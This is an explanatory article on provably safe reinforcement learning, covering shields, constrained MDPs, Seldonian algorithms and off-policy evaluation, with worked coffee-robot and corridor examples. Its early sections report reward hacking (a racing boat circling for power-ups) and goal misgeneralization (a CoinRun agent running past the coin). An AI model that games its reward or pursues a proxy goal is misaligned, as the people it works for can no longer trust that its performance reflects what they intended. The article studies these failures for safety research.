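# Provably safe reinforcement learning: what can be guaranteed when the human objective is incompletely specified

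## What a safety guarantee for a learning agent says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot controlled by one, learns by acting. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The method suits tasks where people know what they want but not how to get it, and *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives chess as an example. Outside games the aim is seldom as clear, because people can rarely write down everything they want, let alone everything they want avoided. Provably safe reinforcement learning is the attempt to put mathematical limits on the harm a learning agent can do. This is hard when the written objective leaves out part of what people care about.

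### The basic model

A Markov decision process (MDP) can model a robot that makes coffee in an office kitchen. At each time step, the kitchen is in some state $s$, which consists of the position of the arm, the level in the mug, and whatever is on the counter. The robot picks an action $a$, such as tilting the pot, and the kitchen moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. The same tilt may fill the mug 98 times out of 100 and spill the other two. A reward function assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

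A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it has observed so far. To compare policies one adds up the rewards, counting later ones for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The sum inside the brackets is the discounted return, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of the policy, $J(\pi)$, is the average return over random outcomes. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for serving a cup and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A cup served at step 3 is then worth about 0.73, and one served at step 5 about 0.59. Discounting alone therefore favors faster service, even though nobody asked for it.

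The robot does not start out knowing the transition probabilities. It tries actions, estimates the return that follows each one, and shifts towards those with the best estimates, while occasionally trying others in case an estimate is wrong. With finitely many states and unlimited tries of every action in every state, procedures of this kind find the best policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that most learning algorithms with formal performance guarantees rely on trying all possible behaviours, which is acceptable when a mistake means spilled coffee but not when the robot is performing surgery.

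### Open objectives and wrong ones

The coffee robot example comes from Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In his version, the counter was always clear during training, but once deployed, the robot finds a vase in the way. Given everything the robot has seen, breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral. Its objective is underspecified, meaning that the stated form or the training data fits several different intentions. Plaut grants that vases could be added to the training data, but the next kitchen will contain some other object that the data doesn't cover.

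The same thing happens in ordinary machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. If the pipeline selects by that score alone, it returns an arbitrary one of them.

An agent trained on the video game CoinRun failed in this way. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping gaps and dodging enemies competently. The reward function was correct throughout. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) calls this type of failure goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from specification gaming, where the designer's specification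 is flawed.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can pass training with the wrong goal if the situations that would reveal it are rare enough. For example, a mouse might be trained in mazes where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, a layout is distinguishing if some policy that is ideal for "go to the corner" loses more than $C$ on "go to the cheese". If the share of distinguishing layouts in training, $\alpha$, is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum, $\varepsilon$, then some policy passes training and still heads for the corner. With $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 1%, $C = 0.5$, and distinguishing layouts making up 90% of deployment, that policy loses more than 0.45 of the scale in deployment. The theorem establishes only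 that such a policy exists, not how often training produces it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma for training environments that are ambiguous between goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) empirically tests a method for predicting which goal an agent will carry into new settings, using over 100 training pipelines and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each. The method fits the data well, but its predictions are not guaranteed bounds.

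A wrong objective is a different problem, in which the agent optimises a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward that ranks some behaviours differently. The result is reward hacking, where the proxy goes up while the true reward goes down or stays poor. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in strictly opposite order.

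Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), though the true values are 1 and 2. The proxy and true rewards are therefore hackable. If the proxy omits only the kitchen, they are not hackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but they become hackable if the robot can randomise. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic with probability 0.6 above cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen always, though the true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, any two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant.

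That standard is strict, because a single bad pair of policies fails it, even if training would never come close to either one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, in which hacking occurs when the policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, some trusted way of behaving. In its traffic example, the base policy is typical human driving, and true reward falls as total commuting time rises.

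Whether an objective is underspecified or wrong affects what one can hope to prove. An agent with an underspecified objective can, in principle, detect that several readings fit and query the human about which is correct. If the objective is wrong, there may be no ambiguity to detect, and better optimisation tends to make things worse.

### The form of a guarantee

Many of the theorems in this field are variations on one statement:

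$$\text{for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}: \quad P_\mu^{\pi}\left(H \le b\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the environment class, the set of possible worlds the theorem covers; $\mu$ is one of those worlds; $H$ is the harm that results when the agent follows $\pi$; $b$ is the bound on that harm; and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. For the coffee robot, $H$ might be the number of vases broken in a year, with $b = 0$ and $\delta = 0.001$. The guarantee is strong mainly because it applies "for every" world in the class. The bound has to hold even in the worst kitchen, so we only need to know that the robot's kitchen belongs to the class. The probability covers chance events in the world, the agent's own randomisation and, in results that rest on a data set, the randomness of the sample.

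A hard guarantee allows no failures. For example, a factory arm never enters the zone around a worker, whatever the learning algorithm proposes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes the usual construction. A check approves an action only if every state that could follow is safe and itself offers another approved action. The check may reject harmless actions, but it must never approve a harmful one. If the system starts in a state with an approved action, it stays safe by induction.

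A probabilistic guarantee allows failures up to a stated rate, such as a guarantee that the robot breaks no vase in at least 999 of 1,000 year-long runs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the aviation standard, a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, and notes that AI risks still cannot be quantified nearly so precisely. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish limits on expected cost from limits on the probability of exceeding a given cost. A limit on expected cost can allow rare, large losses. An average of 0.01 broken vases a day could mean one vase every hundred days or a hundred vases at once every 10,000 days.

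Asymptotic guarantees concern the limit of infinite time, for instance that a robot's choices eventually become as good as any still open to it. They don't specify how long this will take. A robot that has already ruined its prospects can easily meet this standard, because its choices are compared only with the options it has left.

Regret is the shortfall of the agent's performance against a stated comparison policy, summed over time. A regret guarantee might limit the coffee robot's total shortfall against a trained barista to $\sqrt{T}$ cups after $T$ orders, which comes to 100 cups in 10,000, or 1%. Researchers call such a bound sublinear, meaning that the total may keep growing but the average per step goes to zero. A good average can still hide a serious risk when a single failure is fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*,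 therefore multiply the chances of getting through each round instead of adding them. An agent that avoids disaster with probability 0.999 per round has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

### What the theorems are relative to

Without assumptions about the environment, no useful guarantee is possible. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, which Plaut and colleagues use, one action leads to reward 1 forever, the other leads to reward 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Suppose the class of possible environments includes both assignments of rewards to actions. Then any rule for the first move picks wrongly with probability at least one half in at least one of them, so the agent's expected regret there over $T$ later steps is at least $T/2$.

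Hell is a trap, meaning a state from which the agent cannot recover. Some irreversible mistakes are not traps, because they can still be adequately repaired. A broken vase may be one example. Plaut therefore prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible".

Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by how it avoids the problem. Most of it assumes that every error is recoverable, either because someone resets the agent periodically or because the agent can always return to earlier states. A less obvious version of this assumption is to compare the agent with the reference policy only on the states that the agent itself reached. An agent in Hell scores perfectly on that measure because all its remaining actions are equally useless. Asymptotic optimality has the same defect. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of fatal actions or a policy known to be safe. The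 remaining option is help from a mentor, which is a trusted human or policy that can act in the agent's place when asked.

A theorem also depends on how it defines harm. If $H$ counts only collisions with people, it does not cover the vase. The theorem depends too on what feedback the agent is assumed to get, which is easy to overlook. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a second, positive theorem for the mouse. If the mouse is trained against an adversary that always selects the layouts where its regret is largest, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result loses at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment, under any mix of layouts from the same set. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type resisted goal misgeneralization better than standard training, though not always. But the proof requires that designers can train in the distinguishing layouts and that the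 reward is reliable there, and nobody has supplied a reliable reward for the vase.

### Beliefs about the world

Several guarantees concern agents that assign explicit probabilities to hypotheses. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior by how well the hypothesis predicted the data and rescaling. Suppose the coffee robot has a prior of 60% that breaking the vase is bad, 30% that it is neutral and 10% that it is good. If it then makes 10,000 cups on a clear counter, the posterior is still 60%, 30% and 10%, because all three hypotheses predict those cups equally well. A clear answer from the vase's owner would change these probabilities.

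Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that the right data can remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance that remains even with full knowledge. For example, an agent that knows everything about a fair coin still faces even odds on the next flip. Asking a supervisor for help can reduce epistemic uncertainty. The supervisor can't remove an aleatoric risk, but can decide whether to take it.

Bayesian proofs often need realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive prior probability. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. If the owner minds a broken vase only when it holds flowers, and no hypothesis includes flowers, the agent may become very confident in a false hypothesis. Realizability is easier to justify for a board game than for an office full of people.

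One more quantity measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and in nats if it is natural. Suppose a base policy carries the mug past the vase on the left or the right with equal probability, and a new policy goes left 90% of the time. The divergence of the new from the old is about 0.53 bits. Swapping the two gives about 0.74, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and it is infinite if the new policy does anything to which the old one gave probability zero. A cap on it keeps an agent close to behaviour that people already trust. It takes no account of harm, though: going right 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, whichever side the vase is on.

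### Constraints that nobody has written down

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe reinforcement learning" in the literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, agreement with the true objective, and acceptance of human intervention. "Provably safe reinforcement learning" is a narrower term, which the control engineering literature and the survey by Krasowski and colleagues use to mean hard guarantees during both training and operation. Methods such as shields (filters that block unsafe actions) enforce these guarantees. They require a safety specification (a formal definition of unacceptable states, actions or outcomes) and a model that covers all the safety-relevant behavior the real system might show. Krasowski and colleagues state that the approach does not apply where no such model is available.

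Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, is concerned with the constraints that are missing from the specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a foolproof list of unacceptable behaviours is out of reach because their number could be exponentially large. It argues that this is a problem for any scheme that certifies a system against a formal specification, including proposals to combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. The control engineer's proof is still valid when constraints are missing, but it covers only the constraints that were specified. A robot that provably keeps its arm out of a forbidden region will do so on every run, but it may still knock over a vase that someone has left just outside that region.

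## Blocking unsafe actions when the environment model is known

Keeping a robot out of a forbidden region requires blocking actions before entry becomes unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake while it can still stop before the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) therefore compute in advance which actions leave the agent able to avoid the region, and let it choose only among those. The resulting shield does not depend on how the agent learns, so nobody has to verify the neural network that proposes the actions.

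### The specification and the model

Alshiekh and colleagues write their specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step from now on", $X$ means "at the next step", and $F$ means "at some step from now on". Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and its inlet valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear:

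$$G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100) \wedge G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \to XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)$$

Under the last part, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. A matching rule covers opening.

A shield can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation always shows up after finitely many steps. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property, but "the tank is eventually full" is not, because a tank that hasn't filled yet may still fill later. Software can turn any safety property into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one by one and enters an error state as soon as an event breaks the rule. The automaton for the valve has to track the time since the valve last switched.

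The model can be much coarser than a full Markov decision process. For the tank, it consists of two facts: the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second. The model contains no probabilities, but it must allow everything the real tank can do.

### Computing the safe set by hand

The next step is to treat the environment as an opponent in a game. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks the worst outcome that the model allows. The aim is to find every state from which the agent can stay safe forever against such an opponent. Let $W_0$ be the set of states that don't themselves violate the specification, and let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that might follow action $a$ in state $s$. Then compute

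$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{for some action } a,\ \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

until a pass removes nothing. The result is a fixed point, since further passes would leave it unchanged. Each earlier pass removes at least one state, so with finitely many states the procedure always ends.

Take a corridor of six cells with an open stairwell in cell 6. A robot can go left, stay, or go right. Cells 1 to 3 are dry and every action works. Cells 4 and 5 are wet, so an action there either works or fails, and if it fails the robot slides one cell to the right. The possible next cells are:

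| Cell | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 or 6 | 5 or 6 | 6 |

$W_0$ contains cells 1 to 5. The first pass removes cell 5, because every action there might end in the stairwell. Cell 4 stays, because going left from it leads to cell 3 or 5, and both are in $W_0$. The second pass removes cell 4, because every action there might lead to cell 5. The third pass removes nothing, since a robot in cell 3 can stay or go left. The safe set is cells 1, 2 and 3, where the shield blocks only the step right from cell 3.

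Two slips in a row would send a robot in cell 4 down the stairs. The calculation doesn't account for how unlikely that is, though the cell doesn't touch the stairwell and the robot would usually get back.

The game for the tank has 602 states, each of which also records how long ago the valve switched. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, so a level of 94 could reach 100 before the valve may close again. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

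Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never violates the specification, in training or afterwards, and that the shield always leaves it at least one action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible: it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action would carry a non-zero probability of a violation whatever the agent did next. These guarantees depend on the model. If a cleaner mops cell 3, the robot can slide from there into cell 4, which the model excluded. The construction counts any such departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the proof offers no protection in that case.

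The experiments covered grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Computing a shield for the grid worlds, the car or the tank took at most about two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In *Seaquest* the shield did not change the agent's performance. These are small problems, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states.

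### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

If the agent proposes an unsafe action, the system has to take a different one. Krasowski and colleagues sort the 47 provably safe methods in their survey into three types. Suppose a drone's throttle runs from 0 to 10, only settings from 3 to 7 are currently safe, and the agent proposes 9.

Action replacement discards the unsafe setting of 9 and substitutes either a random safe setting or the output of a trusted backup controller. Action projection substitutes the nearest safe setting, 7. Both methods have to stay in place after training because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions they correct.

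Action masking prevents the agent from proposing unsafe actions. With a discrete set of actions, it gives unsafe actions probability zero and rescales the rest. Suppose a corridor robot in cell 3 would go left 20% of the time, stay 30% and go right 50%. If going right is unsafe, masking makes it go left 40% of the time and stay 60%. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range of actions to fit within the safe range, so the drone's 9 becomes 6.6, and a 4, which was already safe, becomes 4.6. Their formula requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, which limits its use.

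They compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, which were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves in a vertical plane while random disturbances push it. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each configuration. All the methods used the same safe set. It was computed so that, from any state in the set, some action keeps the system inside it, whatever disturbance occurs within stated limits.

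None of the protected agents violated the constraints. On the quadrotor, three of the unprotected algorithms violated them almost constantly after training, with mean violation rates of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. One of the three, proximal policy optimization, had no violations when it chose from a discrete set of actions instead, so an unprotected agent can turn out to be safe, but nobody could have guaranteed this in advance.

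Protection also raised the reward in some cases. With an algorithm called soft actor-critic, the mean reward on the quadrotor was −0.88 without protection and between −0.15 and −0.21 with replacement or projection. Projection changed about half of this algorithm's actions, against about 5% for random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because a projected action usually lies on the edge of the safe range, which often leaves few safe actions for the next step. They recommend replacement, with a small penalty in the reward each time the system intervenes. They acknowledge that two small control tasks are limited evidence for ranking the methods. The zero violations, however, follow from the theorem, provided that the system also observes its own state to within the assumed error.

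### Allowing a small risk

The hard shield keeps the corridor robot out of cell 4 forever. If the supply cupboard is in cell 4, the robot is useless. Suppose we know that an action on the wet floor fails 10% of the time. The safest behaviour there is to go left until the floor is dry. The probabilities of falling from cells 4 and 5 are then

$$p_4 = 0.1\,p_5, \qquad p_5 = 0.1 + 0.9\,p_4$$

which gives about 1.1% for cell 4 and 11% for cell 5.

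A probabilistic shield blocks actions whose risk, calculated in this way, is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea. With a limit of 2%, the corridor robot may step into cell 4 and take something from the cupboard. It then has to leave at once, because staying for another step carries a risk of 2.1%. In cell 5 even the safest action carries a risk of 11%, so a fixed limit of 2% would block every action. One remedy is to set the limit relative to the risk of the safest action available.

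Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the total risk. The 1.1% figure assumes that the robot retreats and then stays on the dry floor. If it makes 100 trips to the cupboard, the probability of at least one fall is about 67%.

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses a still weaker requirement. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to the reward and limits the expected total of each:

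$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\right] \le b_i$$

If a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit $b$ is 0.02, a policy that walks straight into the stairwell in one run out of 50 satisfies the constraint. Discounting weakens the constraint further. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a fall at step 38 counts for only 0.018, so a policy that falls down the stairs in every run also satisfies the constraint if it waits until then. Gu and colleagues list other versions. One limits the average cost per step, which has a similar flaw because one fall in 1,000 steps averages only 0.001. Another limits the probability that the undiscounted total exceeds $b$, which counts each fall in full but still permits some falls.

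In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent needs no model because it can learn from experience what to avoid. However, Krasowski and colleagues note that such an agent can be unsafe during training, especially at the start.

### When the dynamics are unknown

In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) look for a middle way in which the agent estimates the model as it goes. They compare the agent to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands, and then hovers a little longer each time.

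The agent starts with a belief about how its actions work, and it can see which states within a fixed distance are unsafe. It estimates transition probabilities from the observed frequencies of each action's outcomes. Before each move, it estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation within a few steps, assuming that it will act as badly as possible afterwards. It rejects any action whose estimated risk reaches a threshold. As it visits a state more often, it looks fewer steps ahead and considers more of the remaining actions. The permitted region, which Hasanbeig and colleagues call the safe padding, therefore grows with experience.

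They tested this on a slippery 20-by-20 grid where the agent had to cross a bridge with unsafe cells on both sides. Without the padding, 36.48% of 500 training episodes ended in an unsafe cell. With it, none did, and training converged in 170 episodes instead of 500. In a version of Pacman with more than 80,000 states, the padding reduced the failure rate from 52.69% to 10.77% over 20,000 episodes.

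The absence of accidents on the grid is less impressive than it looks, because Hasanbeig and colleagues deliberately set the critical threshold at 0.82, close to the 85% probability that an action on the grid works, and matched the viewing distance to the bridge. They acknowledge that someone facing an unknown environment would have to choose both values conservatively. They guarantee that the agent eventually learns a policy that completes the task with the highest possible probability, but they don't bound the number of accidents during learning, and in Pacman there were many. Frequencies from two or three visits can be badly wrong, which is one reason later proposals compute the risk from a Bayesian posterior instead.

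### Goals that no finite sample can settle

For some specifications, no fixed amount of data is enough. Suppose a robot has to cross one of two bridges every day, forever, and must never fall. One bridge never gives way. The other looks identical but gives way with probability one in a billion per crossing, so a robot that keeps using it will eventually fall with probability 1.

A million test crossings would have at most a 0.1% chance of exposing the bad bridge. If they don't expose it, the robot has no evidence about which bridge is bad. It has to use at least one of them infinitely often, so any rule it follows has at least a 50% chance of failing in one of the two possible arrangements. A trillion test crossings would identify the bad bridge in this case, but they would almost certainly miss one that gives way once in a billion billion crossings.

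Yang, Littman and Carbin prove a general result of this kind in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022). They show that no algorithm can guarantee a policy that is probably close to the best one, using a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the desired accuracy, unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met the goal. Neither "never fall" nor "eventually reach the exit" meets this condition. Alur, Bansal and colleagues reach a similar negative conclusion in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Both results are consistent with the guarantee of Hasanbeig and colleagues, which holds only in the limit of infinite experience.

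One solution is to accept a weaker guarantee. The probability that the bad bridge gives way over 10,000 crossings is only 0.001%, so for most purposes either choice is fine. Another is to use prior knowledge. If an engineer can rule out failure probabilities between zero and 1%, then 459 crossings without a fall are good evidence that a bridge is sound, because a bad one would survive that many less than 1% of the time. A shield depends on the same kind of knowledge, because its model must specify which transitions are impossible, and observation alone can never establish that.

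### A vase in cell 2

Suppose the corridor model is perfect and someone puts a vase in cell 2. The specification covers only the stairwell, so the computed safe set stays the same and the shield lets the robot drive through the vase. The proof of minimal interference guarantees this, because the shield may block an action only if it risks violating the specification. The shield can also cause the damage itself. If a robot in cell 3 tries to go right, a shield that picks a safe replacement at random will send it left into the vase half the time.

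A designer who has thought of the vase can forbid cell 2, but every such addition restricts the robot further. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative check may leave a vehicle standing at the side of the road forever. Likewise, if both cell 2 and the stairwell are forbidden in the corridor, a robot in cell 3 is only permitted to stay where it is.

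## Testing a policy on data before it is deployed

A shield requires a model that covers everything the system might do. Without one, a designer can test a new policy on data and deploy it only if it passes. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turn this idea into a general framework. The user defines the undesirable behaviour, and the learning algorithm must limit the probability of returning a policy that shows it. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

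### The constraint

Let $D$ be the data, $a$ the learning algorithm and $a(D)$ the policy it returns. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. If a coffee robot may break a vase on at most 5% of its trips, $g$ is the policy's breakage rate minus 0.05. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

A given policy either meets the limit or doesn't, and $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky data set leads the algorithm to return one that doesn't. The 5% limit on breakages is separate from $\delta$, and a policy that meets it may still break a vase on one trip in 20.

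The user must be able to recognise a broken vase, but doesn't need to know which policies break vases. Ten recorded trips, however, are too few for any algorithm to establish that a policy's breakage rate is below 5%. The framework therefore allows the answer "No Solution Found", after which the robot keeps its existing policy. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the framework, notes that an algorithm that always gives this answer is Seldonian, so a useful algorithm must also find solutions reasonably often. The existing policy carries no guarantee, so if it breaks vases on 8% of trips, it will continue to do so.

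### Choosing a candidate and testing it

In their regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues use 20% of the data to choose a single candidate and the other 80% to test it. The algorithm first searches for the best-performing solution among those likely to pass. It then computes an upper confidence bound on $g$ from the test data and returns the candidate only if the bound is zero or less. The test data must play no part in the choice, because a search through many candidates tends to find one that looks safe by luck on the data used in the search.

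The bound can come from Hoeffding's inequality. For $m$ independent measurements with average $\bar{Z}$, in a range of width $b$, the true mean satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \bar{Z} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose the robot needs a camera system that overlooks at most 5% of the objects on the counter, and its owner has labelled 2,000 photographs of objects. The algorithm uses 400 to choose a detector and 1,600 to test it. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points. A detector that overlooks 24 objects (1.5%) passes, with an upper bound of 4.6%. One that overlooks 40 (2.5%) fails, with a bound of 5.6%, even though its true rate is probably well below the limit.

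Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for every distribution within the range. Student's t-test gives a tighter bound, but it assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions quasi-Seldonian. The approximation is especially poor when harm is rare. The t-test's margin is proportional to the variation in the sample, so after 100 trips without a broken vase, the margin and the upper bound are both zero. Yet a robot with a 1% chance of breaking a vase on each trip has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without breaking one.

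One test used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

### Judging a new policy from old data

Testing a detector on photographs harms nobody, but testing a new way of carrying mugs may break vases. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by estimating how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. Its main tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. If $\ell$ is the loss from action $a$ in situation $x$, then

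$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\ell\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi$ the new one.

Suppose the old policy carried the mug past the left side of the vase on 900 trips and past the right side on 100. It broke the vase on nine of the left-side trips and four of the right-side trips. The new policy would go right 90% of the time. Each right-side trip gets a weight of $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and each left-side trip a weight of $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. The estimated breakage rate is $(9 \times 0.11 + 4 \times 9)/1000$, or 3.7%, compared with 1.3% for the old policy.

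Almost all of that estimate comes from four accidents. Since a single trip can now contribute up to 9, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 35 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) notes that the estimate varies widely when the old policy's probabilities are small. If the old policy never went right, the records contain no information about going right. Sequences of decisions are even harder to evaluate because the weights multiply, so ten such choices in a row can give a single trip a weight of about 3.5 billion.

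*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's return from data collected by other policies. Dividing the importance weights by their sum introduces some bias but can greatly reduce the variance of the estimate (see the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

### Simulated insulin doses

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues applied their framework to a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, the patient injected a dose given by

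$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrates}}{CR}$$

Here $CR$ is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and $CF$ is the amount by which one unit lowers blood glucose. With a target of 108 mg/dL, a reading of 158, a 60-gram meal, $CR = 10$ and $CF = 12.5$, the dose is $4 + 6 = 10$ units. If $CR$ is too small, the doses are too large, and blood glucose can fall low enough to cause confusion, coma or death.

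Each day, the starting policy randomly drew $CR$ from between 8.5 and 11 and $CF$ from between 10 and 15. The patient ate three meals a day, of random size and at random times. The algorithm could narrow the $CR$ and $CF$ ranges to any of 27 alternatives, each covering a quarter of the original area. It had to avoid increasing the prevalence of low blood sugar, with $\delta = 0.05$. Because the policy drew $CR$ and $CF$ only once a day, each day needed only one importance weight.

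In 200 trials, the algorithm never chose a range that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes found an improvement with a month of data and always did with about 180 days. A comparison algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, although its reward also penalised low blood sugar. With about 75 days of data, the comparison algorithm was harmless in roughly 95% of trials, and the constrained algorithm began to return solutions frequently at about the same point. The guarantee therefore had little downside in this experiment, but it mattered mainly for small data sets.

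The algorithm used t-tests, so it was only quasi-Seldonian. It also used a second, approximate patient model to reduce the variance of its estimates. Without that model, harmful changes were more common, though still well below 5%. Thomas and colleagues obtained similar results with ten simulated adults and state that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

The new policies slightly increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint didn't cover. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. This was correct, since each of the 27 alternatives would have increased high blood sugar or lowered the reward. A user who hadn't thought of high blood sugar would have received the first set of policies. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address behaviour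 the user never considered.

### How many clean runs rare harm requires

The absence of harmful changes in 200 trials doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

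For 200 trials the bound is about 1.5%, below the 5% limit in the insulin constraint. The same calculation at 99% confidence, with 4.6 in place of 3, gives the earlier figure of 459 bridge crossings.

Certifying a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. A coffee robot that made one trip a minute would need almost six years without breaking anything, and a single accident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trips. Certifying the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 trillion failure-free runs for the one-in-a-million bound, because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

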